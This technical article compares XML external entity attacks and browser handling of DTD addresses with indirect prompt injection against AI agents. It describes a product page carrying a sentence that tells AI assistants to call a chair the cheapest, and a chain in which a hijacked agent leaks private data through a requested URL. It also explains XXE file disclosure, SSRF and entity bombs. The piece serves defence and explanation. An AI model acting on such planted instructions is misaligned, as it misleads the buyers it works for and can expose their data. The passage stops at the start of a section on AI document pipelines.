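# External DTD references and prompt injection: does refusing to fetch outside resources protect AI agents?

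## How programs and AI agents read documents that point elsewhere

In an XML external entity (XXE) attack, a document makes a program open files or network addresses that the document's author could not reach. Programmers stop these attacks with a setting that keeps the program from fetching anything a document points to. AI agents, language models that can call tools such as a page fetcher, also open addresses they find in documents, and people plant instructions in those documents to mislead the agents. Would a similar setting protect an agent?

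### Parsers, markup and external references

A computer receives a document as a sequence of characters. Software called a parser turns this sequence into a structure that other software can use. For a web page, the structure is a tree in which the page contains a body, the body contains paragraphs, and a paragraph may contain a link.

HTML, the language of web pages, marks this structure with tags, which are names in angle brackets. An element consists of a start tag, an end tag and whatever is between them. A start tag can carry attributes, each usually a name with a value. An image element has an attribute that holds the picture's address, and a link has one that holds the address it leads to.

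XML looks much like HTML, but instead of having a fixed set of element names, it lets the designer of each format choose them, so the same syntax can describe an invoice, a news feed or a drawing. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C, 2011) noted in its guide to HTML that browsers typically have a separate parser for each language.

An XML format can use any names, so a program may need a document type definition (DTD), which lists the ones to expect. *Extensible Markup Language (XML) 1.0 (Fifth Edition)* (Bray, Paoli and colleagues, 2008), the specification of the language, describes the DTD as a grammar for a class of documents. A DTD might state that an invoice has exactly one date and at least one item. Its declarations can be at the top of the document, in a separate file that the document names, or split between the two. The line that introduces them begins with the keyword DOCTYPE. In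 one of the specification's examples, `<!DOCTYPE greeting SYSTEM "hello.dtd">`, the outermost element is a greeting and the DTD is in the file hello.dtd.

HTML also has a DOCTYPE line because its early designers drew on SGML, a markup framework from 1986 that required a DTD for every document. Browsers never used an SGML parser for HTML, according to a book on HTML parsers from the self-publishing site Leanpub, so the DTD never had the role in browsers that it had in SGML. WHATWG's *The HTML syntax*, part of the current HTML standard, still requires the line because browsers tend to lay out a page differently without it. The modern form contains just the word "html" and no address, but many older pages do name a DTD address. For pages in XML syntax, WHATWG tells browsers not to fetch external DTDs or entities outside a short list of standard ones.

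A DTD can also declare entities. The XML specification uses "entity" for any unit of storage, but here it means a named piece of text. An author declares the name once, and the parser inserts the text wherever the name appears between an ampersand and a semicolon. The declaration of an internal entity contains the text itself, while the declaration of an external entity gives a file name or an address, and the parser inserts whatever it finds there. External entities were intended for modest uses, such as the specification's example of boilerplate on a company's website that many documents could share.

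When a parser includes an external entity, it retrieves the entity's text and processes it in place of the name, "as though it were part of the document", in the specification's words. The program that asked for the document then receives one continuous text, part of which came from elsewhere.

An external reference is an address or file name in a document that points to content elsewhere. Examples include the addresses of DTDs, external entities, images and linked pages. Resolving a reference means fetching the content it points to. Until a program does this, the file contains only the text of the address.

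Bray and colleagues divide XML parsers into two classes. A validating parser checks the document against its DTD, so it must read the entire DTD and every external entity that the document refers to. A non-validating parser does not have to read anything beyond the document itself, but if it skips an external entity, it must tell the application that it recognised the entity and did not read it. A parser that fetches nothing can therefore still be a correct XML parser, though its users lose whatever the outside files would have supplied, such as default attribute values or shared boilerplate.

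### How an agent reads a page

A language model takes in text and produces text, and it cannot fetch anything on its own. All the text it works from at a given step is its context. An agent adds tools, which are programs the model can call by writing a request in an agreed format. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), a survey of instructions on the public web that are aimed at AI systems, uses "web agent" broadly to cover systems that operate a browser, chatbots with web search, and narrow tools that watch a page for changes or extract product data from shop listings.

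Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation of a page fetcher for the company's Claude models, sets out the process in detail. Suppose a user gives the address of an article and asks for its main findings:

1. The model decides, from the request and the addresses available to it, that it needs the page, and writes a tool call that contains the address.
2. Anthropic's service retrieves the text at that address. If the file is a PDF, software extracts the text from it.
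3. The text joins the user's request in the context, along with the page's address and the time of retrieval.
4. The model answers, or it calls another tool.

A fetched page may contain more addresses, and the process can then repeat, because the tool accepts addresses from earlier results as well as those the user typed.

Fetched text can be far longer than the user's request. A question may take up twenty tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), while Anthropic estimates that an average 10-kilobyte web page adds about 2,500 and a 500-kilobyte research paper about 125,000. Developers can cap the length of fetched text, and the newer version of the fetch tool lets the model write code that filters a page before its text reaches the context.

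Other software also shapes the text that a model receives. Khodayari and colleagues tested four common forms in which a page reaches a model. Plain text is what remains after a program strips out the tags, so the model cannot tell how the page presented a given sentence. HTML source keeps the tags, attributes, scripts and comments. A raw response adds the headers, lines of technical information that a server sends ahead of the page and that ordinary visitors do not see. A snapshot comes from the page as a browser renders it.

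An agent differs most from an XML parser in the third step. A parser treats a DOCTYPE line and a sentence in a paragraph as different kinds of object, and fixed code handles each by its own rule. In an agent's context, the user's request and the page are both text that the same model interprets. Anthropic's tool labels the fetched text as the result of a tool call, which gives the model some indication of where the text came from. But the label is only another input for the model to consider, and the model can still act on what the page says.

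### Instructions from someone other than the user

Greshake and colleagues introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). It means planting instructions in content that a model will read while working for someone else. The attacker doesn't need access to the application, only a way to put text where the application is likely to retrieve it. Early work on misleading language models had assumed that the attacker was the user, who typed a message meant to override the developer's instructions.

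Greshake and colleagues demonstrated their attacks on Microsoft's Bing chat, which ran on GPT-4 at the time, on code-completion engines, and on their own GPT-4 test applications. Planted text could change what an application did and control whether and how it called other services. They likened this to arbitrary code execution, in which an outsider runs programs of their choice on someone else's machine. They traced the problem to applications that "blur the line between data and instructions".

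Those models are long out of date, and newer ones may comply less often. But the arrangement that Greshake and colleagues described is still in use. Khodayari and colleagues give much the same explanation three years later: applications put the developer's instructions and third-party text into a single natural-language context, with no reliable way to keep them separate. They also stress that the planted text enters during normal operation. The fetcher, the extractor and the model can all be working as intended.

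### A supplier's product page

Suppose a supplier of office chairs publishes a page for one of its models, and a buyer asks an AI agent to compare that chair with two others. The page is ordinary HTML and includes these parts:

- a DOCTYPE line in the older style, which names the address of a DTD on another site;
- a photograph of the chair, which the page names by its address;
- a link to the terms of sale, which are on a separate page;
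- a sentence in the product description that tells AI assistants to call this chair the cheapest.

The DTD address, the photograph and the link to the terms are all external references, but the sentence is contained entirely in the document. It is also an indirect prompt injection, though a mild one, because an agent that followed it would at worst make a false claim about a price.

Khodayari and colleagues found pages of this sort when they searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known phrasings of planted instructions, added results from two search engines for internet-facing servers, and checked the matches. They confirmed 15,387 cases, of which 1,040 promoted some content or product. The promotional cases were on 1,006 pages but only 35 hosts. The true number is probably higher, because a keyword search misses unfamiliar wording and could well miss a supplier's politely phrased request.

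Planted directions can also work when the supplier knows nothing about the customer. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a supplier that could write only the text attached to its own product. It could not change the product's factual record or see anything about the customer. GPT-5 acted as the shopping assistant and six language models took turns as the customer, with 144 test cases for each condition. Planted directions made customers more likely to approve the product than neutral text did, in every combination of test environment and customer model. The average gains were 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three environments.

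Unlike the chair supplier's single sentence, those directions also required the assistant to connect the product to the customer's own needs and offer help with the next steps. The assistant filled in the personal details itself. The customers were simulated, so the size of the effect on real buyers is unknown. Still, the experiments make the supplier's motive easy to understand.

### Fetch, hijack and URL leak

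Three separate things can happen when an agent handles the chair page, and a question about "protecting the agent" can refer to any of them.

A fetch is a request for whatever is at an address. In an automatic fetch, fixed program code makes the request without any decision by the model, as when a browser loads the pictures on a page. In a model-chosen fetch, the model calls a tool with an address. Neither is harmful in itself, and the agent cannot compare the chairs unless something fetches the supplier's page.

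A hijack occurs when the model acts on a planted instruction, whether or not the action succeeds. If the agent tells the buyer that the chair is the cheapest because of an instruction the supplier planted in the page, the supplier has hijacked the agent without any fetch beyond the one that retrieved the page. If a planted instruction leads the model to request another address and the tool refuses, that is still a hijack, even though the request failed.

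A URL leak sends private data to an outsider inside a requested web address (URL). OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites receive the full URL a visitor requests and commonly log it. If a model requests a URL containing the buyer's email address, the site's owner can read the email address in the log. The data has leaked as soon as the request arrives, whatever the site sends back, and the buyer may see nothing unusual in the chat.

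A hijack, a request and a URL leak can form a chain, in which a planted sentence hijacks the model, the model calls the page fetcher, and the requested address carries the data out. Every URL leak involves a request, but most requests leak nothing. A hijack can also do all its damage in the answer to the user, without any request.

OpenAI's defences follow the same division. In its account of designing agents to resist prompt injection, OpenAI describes a check for cases in which planted text has already misled the agent. The check detects when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, then either blocks the transfer or asks the user. OpenAI states in its post on links that its protection against URL leaks does not guarantee that a page is free of misleading or harmful instructions. An agent with that protection could keep the buyer's email address private and still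 report that the chair is the cheapest.

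## What browsers do with a DTD address

When a browser opens the chair supplier's page, it reads the DTD address in the first line but never contacts the site at that address, even though it downloads the page's photograph. Browser makers mostly had reasons other than security for not fetching DTDs, which weakens the case for treating this behavior as a security model for AI agents.

### Ordinary HTML pages

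The HTML standard describes parsing as a series of exact steps, so anyone can check what happens to the address. According to WHATWG's *Parsing HTML documents*, the parser first cuts the page into tokens, such as a start tag or a comment. The DOCTYPE line becomes one token with up to three strings in it: a name, which is normally "html"; a public identifier, which is a formal label such as `-//W3C//DTD XHTML 1.0 Strict//EN`; and a system identifier, which is usually the DTD's address. The parser then does four things:

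1. It stores the three strings in the page's tree.
2. It compares them with lists of old identifiers, treating capital and small letters as equal.
3. If it finds a match, it switches the page to one of two compatibility modes for layout.
4. It goes on to the next token.

Quirks mode imitates the layout of 1990s browsers, and limited-quirks mode does so in only a few respects. More than fifty public identifiers select quirks mode, including those of HTML 2.0 and of DTDs that Netscape and Microsoft wrote for their early browsers. One system identifier, the address of an IBM DTD, also selects it, but the parser only compares the address's characters with a stored string. For two varieties of HTML 4.01, the parser checks whether the doctype line contains an address. If it does, the page gets limited-quirks mode; otherwise it gets full quirks mode. The result is the same even if the address is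 dead.

None of these steps fetches anything. HTML pages do not need a DTD for special characters either, because the parser has a built-in table of their names.

### Pages in XML syntax

When a server labels a page as XML, the browser uses its XML parser, which does handle entities. For this case, WHATWG lists eleven public identifiers, most of them for versions of XHTML (the older name for HTML in XML syntax) or for the mathematical language MathML. All eleven correspond to a single DTD that declares names for characters, such as `nbsp` for a space that prevents a line break. Browsers should use that DTD when a page has one of these identifiers, and should not try to retrieve any other external entity.

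Even the one permitted DTD requires no network request. Thompson (2011), reviewing an early version of the rule for W3C's Technical Architecture Group, found that the DTD's address was a data address, which contains the content itself, in this case 2,125 declarations. Thompson thought the approach had much to recommend it and would drastically cut the load on W3C's servers, but asked why WHATWG had written "should" instead of "must". The current text still uses "should".

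If a page relied on any other external DTD, early versions of Mozilla's browser left out any text defined there, as a user named emk reported in *Undeclared entities are ignored when external DTD not found*. Readers could not tell that a word was missing. Later versions stopped with an error, while Opera at one time printed the entity's name in place of the character.

WHATWG says the rule is meant to make all browsers handle entities "in an interoperable fashion without requiring any network access". It adds that the rule does not strictly violate XML but does "contradict the spirit of XML's requirements". Both points are fair. XML makes such fetching optional for browsers, but the rule goes further by replacing eleven different DTDs with one that none of their authors wrote and barring a whole class of software from reading any others.

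The rule took this form because simpler options had failed. Henri Sivonen, a developer who worked on Mozilla's parsers, explained the problems in a mailing-list discussion in November 2009. Browsers could not ignore all DTDs, Sivonen (2009) argued, because too many existing pages used the character names, as the developers of WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari, had found. Downloading the DTD every time would be slow, and W3C might block the user's whole network for excessive traffic. Keeping local copies of the full DTDs would give elements default attribute values that they did not have in browsers. The remaining option was a local DTD containing only the character names. In another message that day, Sivonen asked the HTML working group to write down a rule of this kind, in which every unknown identifier would lead to an empty file.

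### Why browser makers chose not to fetch

The decision goes back to the design of XML. In *Re: SDD bogus*, a message to other XML developers, Bray (1998) explained why the specification had made external entities optional. Jean Paoli, another of its editors, had argued passionately that automatic inclusion was wrong for browsers. Bray gave the example of a news item that quotes two press releases, each an external entity on a different company's site. Browsers try to show text as soon as it arrives, but this one could show only the first four words before stopping to fetch the first release. That release might contain further entities, each with its own delay.

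Browser developers had trouble loading external DTDs without making everything else wait. In January 2000 a developer with the username nisheeth_mozilla opened a request in Mozilla's bug tracker, *Load external DTDs (entity/entities) (local and remote) if a pref is set*. At the time, Mozilla's browser loaded DTDs only for its own interface or from a special folder on the user's computer. An early patch fetched remote DTDs, but it froze the browser's whole interface until they arrived. *WebKit ignores external (SYSTEM) entity definitions* (Seidel, 2005) records that WebKit's developers left out external entities on purpose because the XML library they used could only load such files while everything else waited.

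Sivonen (2008) gave five objections when a member of the HTML working group pointed out that browsers could, in principle, fetch DTDs:

- So many browsers would request the same few files that they would overwhelm www.w3.org.
- The whole web would depend on that one site, and pages would fail whenever it did.
- XML pages would take longer to parse.
- Some existing pages name a DTD that breaks the rules for XML names, and those pages would stop working.
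- New pages that relied on fetched DTDs would fail badly in browsers already in use.

In a February 2008 post, W3C reported up to 130 million requests a day for DTDs and similar files, with sustained traffic of 350 megabits per second, although the files had not changed in years. Several network addresses at one company each requested DTDs more than 300,000 times a day. W3C had responded to some of the systems making the most requests with error messages, but many kept sending requests for hours or days, which suggests that they did not need the files.

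W3C attributed the vast majority of the requests to programs other than browsers that process markup, for instance to check a document against its DTD. The traffic kept growing. Guild (2009), of W3C's systems team, wrote that surges were overwhelming the site and that extra server capacity filled up as soon as W3C added it. Guild (2011) reported that the team had seen more than half a billion requests in a day and was deliberately slowing its replies. If browsers had fetched DTDs too, the load would have been even larger.

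W3C held that a DTD address only identifies the document type and is not a link to follow. Some readers of the post objected that W3C's own specifications had encouraged software to fetch DTDs. One quoted a passage from HTML 4.01 which states that the address allows software to download the DTD. The objection has some merit, because it is reasonable to assume that a web address leads somewhere.

Some companies and scholars wanted browsers to fetch external DTDs. Some companies built applications in XUL, Mozilla's XML language for user interfaces, and wanted to keep each translation of an interface in a DTD on their own server. Scholars who encoded literary texts in XML wanted DTDs to define short names for rare characters. In June 2007 the Mozilla developer Peter Van der Beken posted a patch that fetched DTDs without freezing the interface, but only from the site that had supplied the page.

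Sivonen conceded in the Mozilla thread that this limit removed the load on W3C and the single point of failure, but argued that it also removed most of the benefit, because a site that hosts both the page and the DTD can insert the text before sending the page. A XUL developer answered that this assumes the server can run programs, and that by the same logic sites could paste their style sheets into every page. The patch stalled when a reviewer asked for better documentation. Sivonen closed the request after a Mozilla meeting in December 2010. Mozilla planned to move XML parsing to a separate thread, and the way its parser loaded external entities did not fit that plan.

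The argument had also reached WHATWG's mailing list in May 2009, in a thread titled *External document subset support*. Brett Zamir, who had already argued for the feature in Mozilla's tracker, proposed that HTML's XML syntax should support external DTDs. Sivonen (2009) replied that this was a lot of complexity for a rare use. Zamir (2009) pointed out that browsers already fetched scripts and style sheets from other sites, which could also fail or become overloaded. Sivonen answered that scripts and styles usually belong to one site, whereas authors copy DTD addresses from page to page without thinking about them. Hickson (2009), who edited the HTML standard, saw arguments on both sides and preferred to leave the question to the XML specifications.

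### Was it a security measure?

Few of these reasons concern an attack on the browser's user. Bray and Seidel wrote about delay, and WHATWG cites consistency. Sivonen compared the load on w3.org to a denial-of-service attack, but the victim would have been W3C.

Security comes up in the discussions mostly as a condition that browsers would have to meet if they ever fetched DTDs. In the Mozilla thread, Sivonen wrote that limiting fetches to the page's own site was necessary "to avoid data leakage", and in the exchange with Zamir he called such a limit a must-have. One participant in that exchange, Zelechovski (2009), did give security as a reason not to fetch, warning that an entity could contain fragments of markup and so insert unwanted content into a page. Zelechovski ranked this risk below WebKit's concern about slow loading.

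By 2013 WebKit had a security test to confirm that it blocked external entities. Proskuryakov (2013), in *External XML entities are not loaded with modern libxml2*, reported that the test had begun to fail for a harmless reason. A newer XML library no longer tried to load the file, so the expected message about a blocked request never appeared.

The common belief is therefore wrong about why browsers adopted the rule, but right about one of its effects. Developers may have considered attacks without recording it, but speed, reliability and compatibility would have been reason enough. Browsers also lost little by not fetching DTDs, because few public pages depended on external ones and a built-in list of character names covered most of those that did. An agent that refused to open any address would lose far more, including access to the supplier's terms of sale.

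### The references that browsers do follow

Late in the Mozilla thread, someone asked why fetching an external entity was more of a privacy risk than fetching an image, and nobody answered. Browsers already fetch images, scripts, style sheets, fonts and frames (pages displayed inside other pages) from any site that a page names. Because the web depends on these automatic fetches, browser makers have focused on limiting what a page can do with the results.

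The main limit is the same-origin policy. An origin consists of the scheme, host and port of an address. `https://shop.example/chairs` and `https://shop.example/terms` have the same origin, but `http://shop.example/chairs` has a different one because its scheme is different, and so does anything on `https://bank.example` because its host is different. A page may generally display or use material from another origin, but its scripts may not read that material. The chair page can show a photograph from another site or display that site in a frame, but its scripts cannot read the photograph's pixels or the text in the frame. A server can lift the restriction for chosen origins by adding a header to its responses, a mechanism called cross-origin resource sharing (CORS).

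The policy exists because a user's browser can reach things that a page's author cannot. The browser may be logged in to a bank or mail account, or be inside a company network that outsiders can't access. If any page could read whatever the browser could fetch, visiting a hostile page would expose all of this.

Unlike an image, which stays a separate object that the page can show but not read, the text of an external entity becomes part of the document, where the page's scripts can read it. A hostile page could name an address on the company network as an external entity and read what came back. Van der Beken's patch and Sivonen's requirement both guarded against this.

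Scripts are the main exception to the separation. When the chair page loads a script from another site, that script runs with all the powers of the chair page. A site that loads another company's advertising or analytics code this way is therefore trusting that company completely.

The same-origin policy also does little to prevent URL leaks. If an attacker runs a script inside a webmail page, the script can put the text of a message into an image address on the attacker's server. The policy only stops the script from reading the image that comes back.

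Content Security Policy addresses part of this gap. A site's owner sends a header with each page that lists, for each kind of resource, the origins the browser may contact. A simple policy might read:

`default-src 'self'; img-src 'self' https://photos.example`

The first part allows the page to load resources only from its own origin. The second sets a separate rule for images, which may also come from `photos.example`. Before each fetch, the browser checks the address against the rule for that kind of resource and refuses to load the resource if they don't match. Because this policy covers scripts, it also blocks scripts written directly into the page unless the owner explicitly permits them. That stops many attacks in which an outsider inserts a script.

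The policy is an allow-list. It protects only sites whose owners have written one, and a careless owner can allow every origin. If the list includes a service on which anyone can open an account, an attacker may be able to collect data there. The policy also doesn't generally stop a page from sending the whole browser tab to a new address. It protects a site against intruders, but because the site's owner writes the list, visitors get no protection from an owner such as the chair supplier, who could allow any host.

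Neither mechanism deals with the meaning of a page's text. The browser displays the instruction for AI assistants to call the chair the cheapest just as it displays the chair's dimensions, which is harmless because a browser never acts on the sentences it displays.

### Exceptions in XML and XSLT

Browsers have not always been strict about external entities. Zamir noted in 2009 that Internet Explorer, then the most widely used browser, fetched external DTDs for XML files, and that Opera had a setting to do so, which was off by default. In 2006, WebKit allowed external entities only in XSLT, a language for turning XML data into a web page or another format. According to a report in WebKit Bugzilla, the developers made this exception to match Internet Explorer.

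Chrome, whose engine descends from WebKit's, later had a flaw that let a specially built page get around the usual restrictions and read files on a visitor's computer by combining an XSLT style sheet with an external entity. Google fixed the flaw, CVE-2023-4357, in August 2023. Browser makers had kept external entities out of normal page loading for decades, but they were still available through XSLT, which few people used.

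Browser makers are now removing XSLT altogether, and this time they cite security. Freed and Röttsches (2025) announced Chrome's plan in *Removing XSLT for a more secure browser*. Their main concern was memory errors in libxslt, the old library that carries out the transformations, rather than external entities. Such errors can let an attacker run code on the user's machine. Only about 0.02% of page loads used XSLT, so it offered little benefit for the risk. They wrote that the teams behind Firefox's and Safari's engines also supported removal.

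Google switched XSLT off in Chrome 158, which became the stable version on 17 November 2026, according to Newswire's *Chrome 158 drops XSLT, New Zealand sitemaps show raw code* (2026). Newswire checked 50 well-known New Zealand websites and found readable sitemaps, which are lists of pages for search engines, on 36 of them. Chrome now displayed nine of the 36 as raw code, though search engines could still use them. Under the 2025 plan, companies and registered sites can keep XSLT until August 2027. Microsoft plans to turn XSLT off in Edge 159 in December 2026 and end its own temporary override in summer 2027, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Edge Retires Native XSLT* (2026).

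XML itself stays in browsers. Freed and Röttsches wrote that Google also intends to replace Chrome's XML parser, which has had serious flaws of its own, with one written in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. WHATWG's rule on external entities was still in the HTML standard on 1 December 2026 and will also apply to the new parser.

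## External entity attacks and why a parser setting stops them

XML parsers in many kinds of software commonly fetched external entities, though browsers rarely used them. These parsers read invoices, product lists and sign-on messages from outsiders, often on servers that also held private files. Anyone who could submit a document could therefore choose a resource for the parser to open. Späth (2015), in *Security Implications of DTD Attacks Against a Wide Range of XML Parsers*, dates the discovery of XXE attacks to 2002. More than a decade later, software from Facebook, Google, SAP and Adobe was still vulnerable to DTD attacks.

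### From a glossary to a private file

Suppose the chair supplier also sends its catalogue to the buyer's purchasing system as an XML file, and wants the description of a chair to include a definition from a public glossary. This takes four steps:

1. At the top of the file, the supplier declares an entity and gives it the glossary's address: `<!ENTITY tilt SYSTEM "https://glossary.example/tilt.txt">`.
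2. In the description, the supplier writes `&tilt;` where the definition should appear.
3. The buyer's parser reaches that name, looks up the declaration and requests the address. The request comes from the buyer's server, and the parser has whatever access the purchasing program has.
4. The parser puts the glossary's text in place of the name and passes the description to the purchasing program.

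This does no harm, but an XXE attack uses the same steps with a different address, such as a file on the buyer's own server or a page on the company's internal network. The purchasing program can open either one, although the supplier has no right to. If the system then shows the supplier the finished description, perhaps as a preview of the listing, the supplier can read what the parser fetched.

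The attacker does not always need to see the result. Späth covers "out-of-band" attacks, in which the parser sends what it has read to an outside server in a further request. When the data is in the requested URL, this is a URL leak that involves no language model.

### What an attacker can gain

The most direct harm is file disclosure. Christian Heimes, a Python developer who maintains a package of safer XML parsers called defusedxml, warns that an attacker may be able to obtain every file the application can read, including configuration files. These often contain passwords. The parser treats the inserted file as XML, so a file that breaks XML's rules causes an error, but many ordinary text files don't break them.

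In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a server to send requests to places that the server can reach but the attacker normally cannot. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) gives internal services and administration pages as examples. A firewall may block outsiders from these but accept requests from a machine inside the network. The attacker can also direct requests at another company, which would see them coming from the server. Heimes notes that even when the fetched file is harmless, its owner learns when, how often and from which network address someone opened the document.

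The third harm is denial of service, which means making a system too busy to do its work. An external entity can cause this by pointing to a server that never answers or to an enormous file. A document called an entity bomb can cause it without any fetch, through internal entities that expand into a huge amount of text.

A small file is enough because nested entities expand exponentially. If each of *n* levels of entities repeats the level below *k* times, the top level expands into *k*ⁿ copies of the original text. The best-known entity bomb, "billion laughs", starts with a three-letter string and has nine levels that each repeat the one below ten times. A file of a few hundred bytes therefore expands into 10⁹ copies of the string, or about 3 gigabytes.

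A version without nesting repeats one long entity many times. Suppose a document defines an entity of 50,000 characters and refers to it 50,000 times by a one-letter name. Each reference is three characters long, so the file has roughly 200,000 characters, but the expanded text has 2.5 billion. A limit on nesting does not prevent this, so parsers also need a limit on the total size of the expanded text.

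### Parser settings from strictest to loosest

The *XML External Entity Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, recommends disabling DTDs entirely as the safest option. If a program needs them, its developers should block external entities and external DTDs. The settings differ between parsers, but they amount to three restrictions.

| Setting | What it stops | What it leaves open |
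|---|---|---|
| Refuse any document with a DOCTYPE | External entities, external DTDs and entity bombs | Fetches through XInclude, schemas and XSLT |
| Accept a DOCTYPE but refuse external entities | Reading files and contacting servers through entities | Entity bombs, and in some parsers the fetch of an external DTD |
| Refuse external DTDs only | The request for the DTD that the DOCTYPE line names | External entities declared in the document itself, and entity bombs |

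With the strictest setting, the parser stops as soon as it sees the DOCTYPE line. Because only a DTD can declare entities, the parser never reaches a harmful declaration. However, it also rejects harmless documents, including an XML version of the chair page with its old-fashioned DOCTYPE line. Some of Microsoft's .NET parsers offer a less strict setting that skips the DTD and reads the rest.

Refusing external entities can take more than one setting, because there are two kinds. General entities appear in the document's text, as the glossary entry did, while parameter entities appear only inside the DTD. Java's usual parsers have a separate switch for each, and OWASP warns that a program needs both for protection.

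Blocking only external DTDs, the closest equivalent to what browsers are popularly said to do, does not stop an XXE attack. An attacker can declare external entities in the document's own opening lines, without a separate DTD file. OWASP recommends blocking external DTDs in addition to using the settings that disable external entities.

A programmer can also let the parser request outside files but answer every request with empty text. OWASP gives a short Java example of this, which is close to what Sivonen proposed for browsers in 2009. Java can also use a catalogue, a list that matches well-known addresses to copies on the same machine.

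These settings are mostly compatible with XML's rules, because under W3C's specification a non-validating parser "MAY, but need not, include the entity's replacement text". But when such a parser skips an external parameter entity, it generally also has to ignore the entity and attribute declarations that follow, because the skipped file might have overridden them. Full validation requires every file, so a developer who needs it has to supply trusted copies or depart from the specification.

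### XInclude, schemas and XSLT

XML has other features that open outside files, and several of them work without DOCTYPE. Oracle's *Java API for XML Processing (JAXP) Security Guide* lists them alongside external entities:

- XInclude lets an element in the document pull in another file. Heimes advises turning it off for untrusted documents, because some libraries cannot restrict it to approved folders.
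- XML Schema is a newer way to describe a type of document. A document can name the address of its schema, and a validating parser may download it.
- XSLT style sheets can import other style sheets and read other XML documents. Some XSLT processors also have extensions that run programs or write files, so Heimes warns against ever running a style sheet from an untrusted source.

Java has three settings for outside access, one for DTDs and entities, one for schemas, and one for style sheets. Each takes a list of permitted protocols. An empty list blocks everything. A list that contains only `file` would prevent SSRF by blocking network requests, but the parser could still read and disclose files on the same machine. Developers who think of the problem only as unwanted network traffic could easily make the mistake of allowing `file`.

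Compressed files need a limit as well. Heimes found that a gigabyte of zeros shrinks to about a megabyte, so a program that unpacks XML automatically can run out of memory even if the file contains no entities. Some components have no setting that makes them safe. OWASP recommends avoiding Java's XMLDecoder, for example, because the XML it reads can create arbitrary objects and run code. Android Developers, Google's guidance for app makers, suggests choosing a different library when the current one has no secure configuration.

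### How the defaults changed

For years, developers had to know about XXE attacks and turn on the protection themselves. Heimes observed that most knew the DOCTYPE line only from HTML and did not realise that it could make a program open a file or contact a server. Safer defaults protect programs even when their developers don't know about these attacks.

One of the most influential changes was in libxml2, a parsing library used by PHP, Apple's iOS and many other systems. According to OWASP, it has blocked XXE attacks by default since version 2.9. A program can undo this with the option `XML_PARSE_NOENT`, which tells the parser to replace every entity with its text. The name describes the result, which has no entities left in it, but can be misread as meaning that the option disables entities.

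GNOME's *Libxml2 2.13.0 released* announced another option, `XML_PARSE_NO_XXE`, for programs that need to expand internal entities but not external ones. The same version turned off the library's own support for web requests unless it is enabled at build time.

Libxml2's protection was later found to have a flaw, CVE-2024-40896. Some programs use a custom handler to supply an entity's content themselves, but in several versions the parser could process the external entity anyway. GNOME's *Libxml2 2.13.3 released* lists the fix. OSV's *JLSEC-2026-468* (2026) shows that the security advisories for the programming language Julia included the same flaw in May 2026. A fix can take a long time to reach everyone because other software carries its own copies of common libraries.

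PHP gets much of its protection from the libxml library. PHP.Watch's *PHP 8.0* explains that PHP 8.0 requires libxml 2.9.0 or later, which made PHP's old switch for blocking external entities largely unnecessary. PHP's developers have discouraged using the switch since then. PHP's *libxml_disable_entity_loader* notes that a "no XXE" option has been available since PHP 8.4. Code that expands entities or loads DTDs still needs explicit protection.

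In September 2018, Heimes stopped one of Python's standard parsers from processing external general entities by default. The parser had opened local files and network connections to obtain DTDs and entities (Heimes, 2018, *bpo-17239*). According to the documentation for Python 3.14, Expat, the library underneath the built-in parsers, does not open local files or network connections by default, but versions before 2.7.2 may still be vulnerable to entity bombs. When Heimes reviewed the popular add-on library lxml, it blocked network access but allowed entities to read local files.

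According to OWASP, several common .NET parsers resolved external entities before version 4.5.2 unless a developer disabled this, though XmlReader was already safe. The old defaults can still apply to an ASP.NET website on an up-to-date server if its configuration file names an older version of .NET or no version.

Java has been much slower to restrict outside access. According to Oracle's guide for Java 26, the default is still to fetch any external entity, DTD, schema or style sheet that a document names. The guide also describes a setting called secure processing, which is on by default for most parsers but blocks outside access only if a programmer explicitly turns it on again.

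The reason is compatibility. *JEP 185*, a proposal from OpenJDK, the open-source project that develops Java, introduced Java's access settings. It recommended blocking outside connections when secure processing is on, but acknowledged that this could cause problems for applications that depend on them, and left the default to implementers. OpenJDK has since been preparing for a stricter default. Java 23 came with a template of strict settings so that developers could find out what would break, as OpenJDK explained in a request to improve the guide.

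Another OpenJDK proposal, *Add W3C DTDs and XSDs to the JDK built-in Catalog*, would give Java local copies of common W3C files, much as browsers have a built-in list of character names. Programs that need only those files would keep working after a ban on fetching. The project's tracker lists *Implement JEP nnn*, which covers the ban, as unresolved.

Programs that need some outside resources could use an allow-list. OpenJDK's *Add JDK specific property for external resource access* notes that the existing settings can permit all web addresses or none, but not only certain sites. The proposed property would let an administrator approve only w3.org, for example. By default, however, it would allow everything unless a programmer explicitly turned on secure processing.

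### Did safer defaults reduce the problem?

The clearest measurements come from Späth, who tested 27 parsers for six programming languages at Ruhr University Bochum in 2015. Every parser went through the same 16 core tests: five for XXE attacks, six for unwanted requests to other systems, three for denial of service, and one each for XInclude and XSLT. Tests of individual settings brought the total to more than 800.

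The Bochum group's larger 2016 study covered 30 parsers and found that 66% were vulnerable in their default configuration. That figure includes entity bombs and other XML attacks, so not all of those parsers would necessarily have disclosed a file. Both studies are good evidence that unsafe defaults were common at the time. They came after the changes to libxml2 and .NET but before Python's, so they don't reliably show how common unsafe defaults are now.

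XXE seems to have become less prominent, judging by yearly rankings from MITRE, which maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. MITRE ranks weaknesses by how often they appear in reported vulnerabilities and how serious those vulnerabilities are. XXE, listed as CWE-611, ranked 17th in 2019, 19th in 2020, 23rd in 2021 and 24th in 2022, and was outside the top 25 from 2023 to 2025.

OWASP's list of the ten main risks to web applications shows a similar change. XXE had its own category in 2017, as the security company Invicti notes, and became part of a broader category for insecure configuration in 2021.

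Safer defaults are a plausible cause of the fall, but the ranking alone can't confirm it. A weakness also drops in a ranking when others become more common, and developers have been moving from XML to simpler formats. XXE flaws still turn up, which Invicti attributes to the amount of important business software that depends on XML, including single sign-on, older web services and office document formats. A company may also carry old parser settings from one system to the next without checking them.

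### XXE flaws in AI document pipelines

An application that answers questions about a company's documents first has to convert PDFs, spreadsheets and notes into plain text. The conversion software is often older than the rest of the application, and many of the file formats contain XML.

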